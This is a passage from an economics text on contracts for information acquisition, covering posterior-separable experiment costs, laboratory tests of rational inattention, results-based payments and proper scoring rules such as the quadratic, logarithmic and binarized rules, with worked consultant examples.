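With more than two states, the coefficients βᵢⱼ can also reflect how hard different questions are. Suppose a country's income per head may be any whole number from 20,000 to 80,000. Pomatto and colleagues compare asking whether it exceeds 50,000 with asking whether it is even. If β is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between two numbers, the even-or-odd question costs several thousand times as much to answer at the same accuracy. Under an entropy cost, with all the numbers equally likely, the two questions cost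 practically the same.

### Solving the agent's problem

Suppose a consultant must choose which experiment to run before predicting whether a product will succeed. The contract pays him 0.6 if he correctly predicts success, 0.4 if he correctly predicts failure, and nothing if he is wrong. The prior probability of success is 1/2, and his cost of experimenting is quadratic.

Start with what he can earn at each belief x. Predicting success is worth 0.6x and predicting failure is worth 0.4(1 − x), so he predicts success whenever x is above 0.4. Now subtract the price of the belief:

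W(x) = max{0.6x, 0.4(1 − x)} − (x − 1/2)².

For any contract, Whitmeyer and Zhang define W(x) as the highest expected payment available to the agent at belief x minus the cost of that belief. The agent then chooses the distribution of posteriors with the highest average W, subject to Bayes plausibility.

The graph of W has two humps, one for each prediction, with peaks at x = 0.3 and x = 0.8. An experiment that leads the agent to these two beliefs is no better for him than not investigating. The beliefs must average to 1/2, so he would reach the lower peak 60 percent of the time. He would then net 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.30, the same as he gets by predicting success without investigating.

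He does better by concavifying W. The straight line 0.1725 + 0.3x touches both humps of the graph without crossing either. It is (x − 0.65)² above the success hump and (x − 0.15)² above the failure hump. These gaps are never negative, and they are zero at x = 0.65 and x = 0.15 respectively. He chooses those two points as his posteriors, and they must have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 to average to 1/2.

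| Posteriors, with probabilities | Expected payment | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (1) | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3000 |
| 0.8 (0.4), 0.3 (0.6) | 0.360 | 0.0600 | 0.3000 |
| 3/4 (0.5), 1/4 (0.5) | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.65 (0.7), 0.15 (0.3) | 0.375 | 0.0525 | 0.3225 |
| 1 (0.5), 0 (0.5) | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

No other experiment can beat 0.3225, the line's height at the prior, for the same reason that none could beat 60 percent for the prosecutor.

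Caplin and colleagues prove that the method works for any posterior-separable cost and any finite number of states. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. A strategy is optimal exactly when some hyperplane lies on or above the net value of every action and touches each action's net value at the beliefs where the agent takes that action. To design contracts, later sections work backwards from the touching points to the payments.

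The consultant in this example runs an unbalanced test because his reward is lopsided. If both correct predictions paid 0.5, the humps would be mirror images, the line would be flat, and he would run the balanced test. Moving 0.1 of the reward from correct predictions of failure to correct predictions of success makes him predict success 70 percent of the time instead of 50. It also makes his predictions of success less reliable than his predictions of failure, since he is 65 percent sure when he predicts success and 85 percent sure when he predicts failure.

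If the prior changes but the function c doesn't, the same line still touches the same humps. So at any prior between 0.15 and 0.65, the agent chooses the same two posteriors, and only their probabilities change. At a prior of 0.4, for example, he reaches each half the time. At a prior of 0.7, he predicts success without investigating. Caplin and colleagues call costs with a c that doesn't depend on the prior uniformly posterior-separable. Entropy and quadratic costs are both examples.

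### Should the same experiment cost the same at every prior?

If c is kept fixed, the same test can cost less when the agent is already nearly sure of the answer. Suppose the balanced test, which is right three times in four, is run on a product with a 0.9 chance of success. The posteriors are about 0.96 and 0.75, both close to the prior, so the quadratic cost is only 0.0096, compared with 0.0625 at a prior of 0.5. This lower cost may be reasonable for someone reading a report, since a reader who is nearly sure can skim. It looks wrong for physical research, because the consultant makes the same phone calls and pays the same phone bill at either prior.

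Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini pressed this objection in a 2022 article, arguing that many costs defined on beliefs could not have come from any fixed assignment of costs to experiments. Gentzkow and Kamenica had offered a way around it in 2014, which Yoder explains. They measure the fall in uncertainty for an imaginary observer whose prior never changes. If that prior is 1/2, the balanced test costs 0.0625 whatever the client believes. The agent's posterior determines the observer's, so one can still write the cost as an average over the agent's posteriors, but the cost assigned to each posterior then depends on the agent's prior. The log-likelihood cost has the same property. When Pomatto and colleagues write it in terms of beliefs, they divide each state's coefficients by its prior probability, which keeps the experiment's cost the same whatever the prior.

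The objection therefore changes very little for a single contract with a known, shared prior. The agent's price for each belief still follows some convex function, and the tangent line works as before. The objection matters when the prior changes. A firm that estimated its consultant's costs on even-odds products and applied the same c to near-certain ones would greatly underestimate the cost of researching them.

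A set-up cost is a more serious problem for this family, because the total cost is no longer an average of prices. Suppose the consultant must rent a laboratory before he can learn anything. He can find the best experiment as before, but he must then compare its gain with the rent. In the example, the best experiment nets him only 0.0225 more than doing nothing, so he does no research if the rent is higher than that. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) develops a wider family of costs, called f-information, that includes the posterior-separable ones. Under a contract, an agent with these more general costs may face a problem that no longer reduces to a line resting on a graph.

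### Laboratory tests

The best-known tests are in Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). Subjects looked at 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to work out which of two mixtures they were seeing, with no time limit. They could have counted the balls, but few did, so their errors reveal how much effort they thought the reward was worth. The subjects were processing information rather than producing it, so the results may apply better to an analyst at a desk than to a company running a clinical trial.

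In the test of incentives, 52 students saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a one percent chance of winning $40. Each student answered 50 questions at each reward level. Average accuracy was 67 percent at the lowest reward and 75 percent at the highest. Dean and Neligh found that 81 percent of the students did not depart significantly from behavior that some cost of information could explain. They admit that this test is easy to pass, since it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

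Specific cost formulas do much worse. If all students share one cost, scaled so that they are right 67 percent of the time for 5 points, then for 40 points the quadratic cost predicts that they are always right, the entropy cost predicts more than 99 percent accuracy, and the log-likelihood cost predicts about 95 percent. Actual accuracy at 40 points was only 71 percent, based on the choice frequencies in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

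Averages can mislead here, because some students stayed near 50 percent accuracy at every reward and others were nearly perfect even at the lowest. But Dean and Neligh also tested the entropy cost for each student separately. In 221 comparisons between two rewards, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than that cost predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8. A posterior-separable cost can still fit a slow response if it rises steeply enough, so these results are stronger evidence against the usual formulas than against the whole family. They do suggest that a principal who relies on one of the usual formulas will overestimate how much a bigger bonus improves accuracy.

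In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, adding an option led subjects to choose an existing one more often. The 28 subjects chose between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more than 50 in one state and less in the other. The gamble was hardly worth studying, and subjects took it only 28 percent of the time when it was the better choice. Dean and Neligh then added a third option worth 100 points in the state where the gamble paid less and nothing otherwise. This gave subjects a reason to look at the screen, and some who looked discovered that the gamble was best. Subjects then chose the gamble 56 percent of the time in that state. Likewise, a contract that offers a large reward for one report can make a different report more common.

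The prediction about priors held only in part. Dean and Neligh tested it on 54 subjects by raising the probability of one state from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. For some subjects, the new prior lay beyond the posteriors they had reached at even odds, so they should have stopped looking and always given the more likely answer. About 30 percent of them did so, compared with at most 13 percent of the subjects who should have kept looking. Those who should have kept looking reached roughly the same posteriors as before, as a fixed c implies.

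The entropy cost also fails to explain how accuracy varied with the number of red balls. When that number could be anything from 47 to 54, or from a wider range, subjects made more mistakes close to 50. Under entropy they should have been equally accurate throughout, because only the payoffs matter and those were the same for 51 red balls as for 54. The log-likelihood cost can allow for such differences, as can a cost due to Hébert and Woodford that makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) applies the Hébert and Woodford cost to tasks of this kind.

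More recent work challenges the whole family. Suppose our consultant earns 0.5 for a correct prediction and will hear a colleague's verdict for free after doing his own research. Running the balanced test nets him 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125. If he skips the research and repeats the colleague's verdict, which is right with probability q, he expects to earn q/2. So he should investigate only if q is below 0.625, and in that case he should ignore the colleague, whose verdict is less reliable than his own.

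In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested this prediction in an online experiment with 993 people and a grid of 225 balls. In the first part, raising the reward for a correct answer from 5 cents to $1.25 increased accuracy from 63 to 69 percent. In the second part, people studied a grid, made a guess, and then saw the guess of someone from the first part. About 20 percent of those who had spent at least ten seconds on the grid changed their answer when the other person disagreed. People who expected to see a badly paid person's guess should also have studied the grid at least as long as the others, but on average they spent about six seconds less.

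Dasaratha and He suggest that costs may rise as a person goes on. For example, someone who loses his place while counting may decide to trust the other guess rather than start again. They also acknowledge that the time difference could be an artefact, since each person had practised at the same rate of pay as the person whose guess they later saw. The changed answers are harder to dismiss. Dasaratha and He report that Tommaso Denti found violations of posterior separability in Dean and Neligh's data too.

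Higher pay may not always increase attention. Caplin, Martin and colleagues reanalysed several experiments and could reject a fixed capacity for attention in Dean and Neligh's ball task, a shape-recognition task and a counting task, but not in a task where people judged the size of an angle. In a job like the angle task, a larger bonus may raise the expert's income without improving his accuracy.

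The tangent line argument also depends on the agent knowing his own costs. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier, at different rewards for accuracy. Their offers rose with the reward, but by less than they would have if people had judged their own attention correctly, and experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

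## Paying for the experiment itself or for its verifiable result

The touching points show what an agent will do under a given contract. The principal starts instead with the experiment she wants and looks for payments that will get the agent to run it. This is easiest if she can see which experiment he runs, because she can then use what Yoder calls a methods-based contract, in which pay depends on the experiment itself. In the simplest version, which Whitmeyer and Zhang describe, she pays a fixed amount if the agent runs the experiment she asked for and nothing otherwise. The amount only has to cover the cost of the experiment plus what he could earn elsewhere (his outside option). Economists call this total the first-best cost, and he would turn down any contract that paid less.

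In the small example, suppose the outside option is worth zero, and let d be the distance of a posterior from 1/2. At that posterior the principal expects to earn 1 + 2d, and its price is d². The difference, 1 + 2d − d², rises until d reaches 1/2, where the belief is 0 or 1, so full revelation is best. It costs her 1/4 and raises her expected earnings from 1 to 2, which leaves her 1.75. The trial sale would leave her about 1.51 and the balanced test about 1.44.

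She buys certainty only because experiments cost little here. If every experiment cost four times as much, the difference would be 1 + 2d − 4d², which is highest at d = 1/4, so she would buy the balanced test instead.

### What a result leaves out

Often the principal sees only what the agent found. Yoder's example is an attorney who retrieves a few documents, discovers that they reveal gross negligence, and ends the investigation. The client can read the documents, but she can't see what the attorney would have done if they had contained nothing useful. The attorney might have spent three months on interviews, or might have stopped and sent a final invoice.

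Suppose a firm wants the balanced test, at its original cost of 1/16, and verifies that the posterior is 3/4. That posterior could have come from the balanced test, the trial sale, or a study that costs only 1/64 and reaches 3/4 a fifth of the time and 7/16 otherwise. In Rappoport's setup in *Essays in Information Economics and Monotone Comparative Statics*, the contract can depend on the posterior that occurred, but not on the posteriors that might have occurred or on their probabilities. Yoder calls such a contract results-based.

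A simple results-based contract still gets the firm its test. It pays 1/16 if the verified posterior is 1/4 or 3/4, and nothing otherwise.

| What the agent does | Expected payment | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced test | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Balanced test if a coin lands heads, otherwise nothing | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0 |
| Cheap study | 0.0125 | 0.0156 | −0.0031 |
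| Trial sale | 0.0375 | 0.0938 | −0.0563 |
| Strict test | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.2500 | −0.2500 |

The tangent line covers the deviations missing from the table. At 1/4 and 3/4 the payment equals the price of the belief, so the agent nets zero. At any other belief he is paid nothing and loses the price, so his net payoff is zero at 1/2 and negative elsewhere. A flat line at height zero therefore lies on or above the graph of his net payoff and touches it at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. No experiment nets him more than zero, so the balanced test is one of his best choices, and the firm pays exactly the first-best cost.

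But the expert is only indifferent between the balanced test, no work, and any lottery between the two. A small bonus breaks the tie. If he is paid 0.07 for either of the two results, the line rises to 0.0075 and touches the graph only at 1/4 and 3/4, so he strictly prefers the test. If the principal pays exactly the first-best cost, some tie always remains, since by definition the expert then does no better than if he had refused the job. Economists usually assume that he settles ties in the principal's favour.

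The firm could also have paid (x − 1/2)² after every verified posterior x. On average, this payment would equal the cost of whichever experiment the agent ran, so he would be indifferent among all experiments and the firm would have to trust him to run the one it asked for. Paying only for the two results the firm wants removes most of that indifference at no extra cost.

### Paying each result its price

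*Incentivizing Information Design* (Rappoport and Somma, 2017) examines how far this method goes for a general family of costs that includes entropy. If the agent is risk neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay, the principal gets her first-best experiment at its first-best cost. This holds even under limited liability, where she can never make him pay her.

Limited liability seems to be an obstacle because the price of a result can be negative. If the consultant runs the balanced test on a product with a 0.9 chance of success, a good result has probability 0.7 and raises the belief to about 0.964, while a bad one lowers it to 0.75. If the firm measures the price of a belief x as (x − 1/2)² − 0.16, so that staying at 0.9 is free, the good result has a price of 0.0556 and the bad one a price of −0.0975. These average to the test's cost of 0.0096, but a consultant paid exactly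 the price of each result would owe the firm money whenever the result was bad.

An affine payment fixes this without changing his incentives. The firm adds 0.8 × (0.9 − x), which averages to zero under every experiment. The good result now pays 0.0041 and the bad one 0.0225, and the average is still 0.0096. In Yoder's description of Rappoport and Somma's payment rule, the principal reimburses the cost of the realised posterior and adjusts the payment by an affine function tangent to the cost curve at the prior. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the payment is never negative.

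In the usual model of hidden effort, a salesman whom his employer can't fine earns a rent, because he could slack off, sometimes succeed by luck, and lose nothing otherwise. The consultant can't profit from luck, because whenever he reaches a posterior of 3/4 he has in effect incurred the cost assigned to that posterior. If he skimps on the work, his expected pay therefore falls at least as fast as his cost. The argument depends heavily on posterior-separable costs, under which the cost of an experiment is exactly the average of the costs assigned to the posteriors it produces.

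### An agent who dislikes risk

A risk-averse agent values each extra dollar less than the last, so pay that varies with the result is worth less to him than a fixed payment equal to its average. The first-best contract would therefore give him a fixed fee. This changes nothing for the balanced test, because its two results have the same price and he is already paid the same for either.

The strict test is more expensive to buy because a pass, which makes success certain, has a price of 1/4, while a failure, which leaves the probability of success at 3/8, has a price of 1/64. These prices are measured in utility to the agent. If the firm pays him the price of each result, he gets sixteen times as much utility after a pass as after a failure, and the firm must pay him extra on average to bear that risk.

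Suppose the firm instead offers a flat fee worth 1/16 after either result of the strict test and nothing after any other. The strict test then nets him zero, but he can run a quick study that ends at 3/8 or 5/8 with equal probability, at a cost of 1/64. He collects the fee half the time, for an expected 1/32, and nets 1/64 on average. The quick study produces the easy result at lower cost, but it will never prove that a product works.

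The firm can stop him by imposing a penalty worth about 0.035 for every result other than 3/8 and certainty, which makes the strict test a best choice again. He never pays the fine if he runs that test, so the firm gets it for a flat fee, at the first-best cost. Rappoport and Somma's other efficiency result, for a risk-averse agent whom the principal can fine, works the same way.

When the agent is both risk averse and protected by limited liability, the principal generally pays more than the first-best cost. Rappoport reports that the principal achieves her first best if and only if she wants a "symmetric" experiment, one whose results all cost the same to generate. Suppose, for example, that the agent values money at its square root. The firm spends 3.25 times the first-best cost if it pays each result of the strict test its price, and 1.8 times the first-best cost under the cheapest contract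 without fines. The cheapest contract gives the agent a reward worth 0.147 after a pass and 0.058 after a failure, a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 16. The narrower gap exposes him to less risk, but to achieve it the firm has to overpay for the easy result, and he keeps a rent worth about a fifth of his cost.

The firm may then decide to buy a different experiment. Rappoport finds that the principal distorts her choice towards less asymmetric experiments and still leaves the agent a rent. This disfavors projects that usually yield little and occasionally yield something conclusive, as a good deal of exploratory research seems to do.

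### One word, two procedures

All of this assumes that the principal can verify the belief that a result justifies. But a consultant may write only "build" or "do not build", and how informative that report is depends on how he arrived at it. *Information Design with Agency* (Bizzotto, Perez-Richet and Vigier, 2020) studies this situation with an agent whose only choice is whether to adopt the procedure that the principal designed, at a cost k, or keep his old one for free. Both procedures can produce the same reports, and the principal pays the agent according to which report he delivers.

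In their example, a municipality wants the ministry of transport to build a new line, and the ministry will build it only if it thinks the probability that the line is worthwhile is at least 1/2. Suppose the prior is 0.2. The consultant's old procedure recommends each option half the time, so a recommendation to build can't raise the ministry's belief above 0.4. The municipality would like a study designed like the prosecutor's investigation. It would recommend building with probability 0.4, which would raise the ministry's belief to exactly 1/2, and would otherwise show that the line isn't worthwhile.

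The new study leads the consultant to advise "do not build" 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the old procedure. The municipality should therefore pay him only when he gives that advice, even though it wants the line. Switching to the new study raises his chance of payment by 0.1, so a payment of 10k just covers his switching cost of k. His expected payment is 6k, which leaves him a rent of 5k after that cost. In general, if the advice that earns payment has probability p under the new procedure and φ under the old one, the payment is k/(p − φ), and the principal's expected cost exceeds k by kφ/(p − φ).

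Limited liability makes this expensive. If the municipality could fine him, it would pay him 5k for "do not build" and charge him 5k for "build". His expected payment would then be zero under the old procedure and k under the new one, and k is the first-best cost.

Rappoport and Somma's risk-neutral agent can deviate to any experiment and earns no rent, while the consultant here has only one alternative and earns five times his cost. This is surprising at first, because Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that taking options away from the agent makes the remaining experiments cheaper to obtain. The results differ because Rappoport and Somma's principal sees a verified belief, and a belief of 3/4 means the same thing whichever experiment produced it. The consultant's principal sees only a recommendation, and the meaning of "do not build" depends on which procedure he used. If the new procedure used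 different words for its recommendations, the consultant's report would reveal which procedure he had used, and the problem would disappear.

The extra cost also changes which study is worth buying. It depends on the total probability of one recommendation and is not an average over posteriors, so ordinary concavification no longer finds the best study. Bizzotto and colleagues first choose the belief at which the consultant is paid and its probability, then concavify only the remainder. As k rises, the municipality recommends building less often, until it commissions a study that reveals the truth. "Do not build" then has probability 0.8, and the expected payment falls from 6k to about 2.7k. The ministry ends up better informed because the consultant is hard to monitor. At even higher values of k, the municipality lets the consultant use his old procedure.

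### How hard is the evidence?

A contract that pays based on verified beliefs requires evidence that the agent can neither fake nor hide. Registered clinical trials are the best example, because the law requires their results to be made public. The registry entry also describes the trial's design, so a principal may be able to pay for the method itself. A regulator may not need to pay at all. Wittbrodt and Yoder study a regulator that, like the US Food and Drug Administration, can't pay drug companies but can decide which trials it will accept.

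The premise fits lawyers less well. American professional rules require an attorney to give clients the information they need to decide whether to sue. In a lawsuit, the attorney must hand over relevant evidence on request and may not falsify or conceal it, though private notes stay protected. Yoder concedes that the premise fits criminal prosecutors better, since they must disclose evidence that favours the defendant even if nobody asks for it.

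He also names the cases it excludes. A scout's impressions are unverifiable, so paying for them requires other methods. An analyst who builds a proprietary model of credit risk can show the client its output, but the output means little if the client doesn't know how the analyst built the model, much like the consultant's "do not build". Academic researchers often can't falsify a result but can leave one out.

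A consultant who can leave out results can badly mislead a client. Suppose he phones customers about a product, and each answer either multiplies or divides its odds of success by 1.2. From even odds, it takes six more answers of one kind than of the other to reach a belief of about 3/4 or 1/4. An honest consultant needs about 33 calls on average to get there. One who can hide answers stops as soon as he has six of either kind, which takes at most 11 calls, and shows the client only those six. Six favorable answers are real evidence and seem to justify a belief of 3/4, but the products he presents this way succeed only 62 percent of the time. Paying equally for good and bad news doesn't help, because he hides answers to save himself 22 or more calls on a typical job, whichever result he reports.

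## Paying for an honest report

A client who can't check her consultant's evidence can still compare his report with what happens. Suppose he already believes that a product will succeed with probability q, which only he knows. He reports a probability r, and later the product either succeeds (x = 1) or fails (x = 0). A scoring rule is a payment s(r, x) that depends on the report and the outcome.

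If the consultant cares only about his average pay, reporting r is worth

q × s(r, 1) + (1 − q) × s(r, 0)

to him. The rule is proper if, whatever his belief, reporting it earns him at least as much as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report earns him less.

The most natural rule, which pays the expert the probability he gave to whatever happened, fails this test. He receives r after a success and 1 − r after a failure. If he believes the probability of success is 0.75, he expects 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 from an honest report and 0.75 from claiming to be certain of success, so he exaggerates. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the equivalent rule for forecasts of a continuous quantity also fails, because it rewards a forecaster for putting too much probability on the values he thinks most likely.

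### The Savage representation

For a fixed report r, the consultant's expected pay plotted against his belief q is a straight line, with height s(r, 0) at q = 0 and s(r, 1) at q = 1. A scoring rule is therefore a collection of lines, one for each report. Let G(q) be his expected pay at belief q if he reports honestly.

If the rule is proper, then at each belief q the line for report q is at least as high as every other line. G is therefore the maximum of all the lines, and the maximum of any collection of straight lines is convex. The line for report r never rises above G and touches it at q = r, so it is a supporting line of G.

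The argument also runs backwards. Take any convex function G, and at each r choose a supporting line. Where G is smooth this is the tangent, and at a kink it can be any line that passes through the kink and stays on or below G. Write G′(r) for the line's slope, and pay the consultant the line's height at whichever end matches the outcome:

s(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) G′(r)

s(r, 0) = G(r) − r G′(r)

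If his belief is q and he reports r, his expected payment is the height of line r at q, which is at most G(q). An honest report gives him an expected payment of G(q), so the rule is proper. If G has no straight stretches, each line touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper.

A scoring rule is proper exactly when its payments come from the supporting lines of a convex function of belief. This result is called the Savage representation, after Savage's 1971 article, though John McCarthy had published a version in 1956. With three or more states, planes or hyperplanes replace the lines and the proof is the same. Gneiting and Raftery made the result fully rigorous, allowing for rules that impose an infinite penalty when an event the forecaster had called impossible happens.

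### Two standard rules

Take G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), whose slope is 2q − 1. The formulas give s(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)² and s(r, 0) = 1 − r², or in one line

s(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)².

Under the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, a consultant who believes the probability is q but reports r expects to earn (q − r)² less than by reporting q.

If G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), its slope is ln(q/(1 − q)), and the payments simplify to ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure, which is the logarithmic rule. These amounts are never positive, so in practice the client would add a fixed fee.

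| Report | Quadratic: success | Quadratic: failure | Logarithmic: success | Logarithmic: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.438 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.190 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.020 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

The infinite fine in the last row makes the logarithmic rule hard to use with an agent who has limited liability, because no fixed fee can cover it. The client would have to forbid reports too close to certainty.

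With many possible outcomes, a forecaster's score under the logarithmic rule depends only on the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report José-Miguel Bernardo's 1979 result that, for smooth forecasts of a continuous quantity, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Whether this is desirable depends on the job. If sales turn out to be 100 units, a forecaster who thought they would be 99 and one who thought they would be 10 can get the same score. Meteorologists often prefer rules that give better scores to forecasts closer to the outcome.

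### Every decision contains a proper rule

A client can also build a proper rule from her decision. She asks for the consultant's belief, works out which action would be best if the report were true, and pays him a share of what that action would earn in the state that occurs. G is then a share of the client's expected earnings. If he lies, he can only move her to an action that he thinks is worse for both of them. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a paper on how researchers should score people's decisions, gives this construction in general form.

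Suppose the client only wants to know which of two states is likelier, and pays 1 for a correct prediction and nothing otherwise. Then G(q) = max(q, 1 − q). The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as predicting success and earn the same. The cautious firm that launches only above 90 percent has a different kink. If a successful launch earns it 1 and a failed one loses 9, and the consultant gets a tenth of the result, then G(q) is zero up to 0.9 and q − 0.9 after that. (The client must learn whether the product would have succeeded even when she doesn't launch it, or she can't base payment on the state in every case.)

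Adding up many such decisions gives the quadratic rule. Imagine that the client sells tickets that pay 1 if the product succeeds, at every price from 0 to 1, and treats the report r as an order for all the tickets priced below r. The consultant wants every ticket that costs less than his belief and none that costs more, so he reports his belief. If there are equally many tickets at each price, his payoff follows the quadratic rule, apart from a fixed payment after a failure. The logarithmic rule corresponds to about 25 times as many tickets around a price of 0.01 as around 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery trace this view to Mark Schervish, who in 1989 treated proper rules as weighted collections of two-action decisions. The client can choose among proper rules by putting the weight on the beliefs at which her own decision might change.

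### What a proper rule pays for learning

So far the consultant has arrived with his belief ready-made. If he still has to investigate, the same function G gives the value of doing so. With posterior qₛ he will earn G(qₛ), and without investigating he earns G(p), where p is the prior. His gain from an experiment, before its cost, is therefore

Σ over s of τ(s) G(qₛ) − G(p).

The gain is never negative, because G is convex and the posteriors average to the prior, but it can be tiny. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that under a proper rule the agent may gain less than the research costs him, and that the gain differs greatly between proper rules. The table gives the gain from each experiment in the small example, where the prior is 1/2. The nearly flat rule pays 0.99 plus a hundredth of the quadratic payment.

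| Rule | Trial sale | Balanced test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly flat | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Quadratic | 0.094 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Logarithmic | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.164 |
| 1 for a correct prediction | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cautious firm's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| *Cost to the agent* | *0.094* | *0.0625* | *0.0625* |

The nearly flat rule is strictly proper, so a consultant paid by it will report honestly, but it gives him so little reason to investigate that he will have learned nothing. The cautious firm's rule gives no reward for the trial sale or the balanced test, because neither moves the belief above 0.9 and G is flat below that point. The incentive to investigate depends on how much G bends between the posteriors. When payments are capped, a single kink in G at the prior motivates an agent best, as Liu and Saona confirm for two states.

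Under the quadratic rule, G(q) = 3/4 + (q − 1/2)² is the agent's cost function plus a constant, so he is indifferent among all experiments, as he was when the firm paid the price of each verified posterior. If the client halves the payments, he runs no experiment, and if she doubles them, his best choice is full revelation. No multiple of the quadratic rule makes the balanced test his only best choice, so she would have to change the shape of G as well as its scale.

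### When the expert dislikes risk

The proofs above assume that the consultant cares only about his average pay. Suppose instead that he values money at its square root, believes the product will succeed with probability 0.75, and is paid by the quadratic rule.

| Report | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 0.892 |
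| 0.70 | 0.9100 | 0.5100 | 0.8100 | 0.894 |
| 0.50 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.866 |

Reporting 0.70 slightly lowers his average payment but narrows the gap between the two payments, and he prefers it. His best report is about 0.69. Someone who disliked risk much more would report 0.5 and receive 0.75 for certain. Liu and Saona cite a 2012 result by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller that risk-averse agents generally shift their reports towards even odds.

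If the client knows the consultant's utility function, she can offset it by paying the amount of money whose utility equals the payment that would be proper for a risk-neutral agent. For the square-root consultant, she pays the square of the quadratic payment, so his utility equals the original payment. An honest report of 0.75 then pays 0.879 after a success and 0.191 after a failure. Alternatively, she can keep the original rule and correct the report, reading 0.69 as 0.75.

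Both methods need a good estimate of how much the expert dislikes risk. Liu and Saona ask which cash payments keep honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion, for agents with exponential utility, whose dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule do so. One ignores the report, and the other pays a high amount if the state the expert called likelier occurs and a low amount otherwise. So with cash alone, a client who knows nothing about the expert's attitude to risk can find out which state he thinks is likelier but not how sure he is.

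She can find out more if she pays him in lottery tickets. The idea goes back to Cedric Smith in 1961, and *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) credits Hossain and Okui with making it popular. There is a fixed prize, say $8, and the report determines his chance of winning it, which is 1 − (r − x)². If u is his utility function, his expected utility is

u(0) + [u(8) − u(0)] × (his overall chance of winning).

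The term in square brackets is positive for anyone who likes money, and the report doesn't affect it, so the expert maximises his overall chance of winning. That chance is the average of the quadratic payment, which is highest when he is honest. His attitude to risk doesn't affect his report because he can end up with only two amounts. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, implement this by drawing a random number and paying the prize if the prediction error is smaller than that number.

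### Do people respond as the theory says?

By 2022 the lottery-ticket rule had become the preferred method in experimental economics, partly because early tests found that it beat the quadratic rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the rule in a setting where the correct belief was known. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the chance (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent) that a red urn, rather than a blue one, had been picked at random. They had to report that chance before seeing any further evidence, so the right answer was the number on the screen. The prize was $8.

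Danz and colleagues told every group, each of about 60 people, that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in how much else they knew about the payment rule.

| What participants knew | Wrong reports, all rounds | Wrong reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Of all reports in those rounds, wrong and towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
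| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

So the people who could see the incentives were the most likely to misreport, and the errors averaged about 17 percentage points. Another group started with no numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

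Risk aversion can't explain this, since in theory it doesn't change the best report under this rule, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A better explanation is that lying costs them little. With a true chance of 80 percent, an honest report wins with probability 0.96 if the urn is red and 0.36 if it is blue, or 0.84 overall. A report of 70 percent changes these to 0.91 and 0.51, or 0.83 overall. The participant gives up one percentage point overall, worth 8 cents, but gains 15 points if the urn is blue. Someone who considers the two cases separately may well find that attractive. One participant answered 50 percent because that report wins three times in four whichever urn it is.

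Danz and colleagues checked this by removing the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of tickets, one red and one blue, and told them that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 or 30 percent. The lottery-ticket rule attaches these same pairs to different reports. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the probability was 20 percent, about half chose a more even pair than the best one, and about a fifth chose a less even one. Nobody had told these people which choice was best, so the test is harsher than the urn test, but it suggests that the payments themselves push people towards the middle.

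The cash version of the quadratic rule has the same problem. In an online test with 60 people in each group, 39.2 percent of reports at uneven odds were wrong when participants saw the numbers, compared with 25.6 percent when they didn't.

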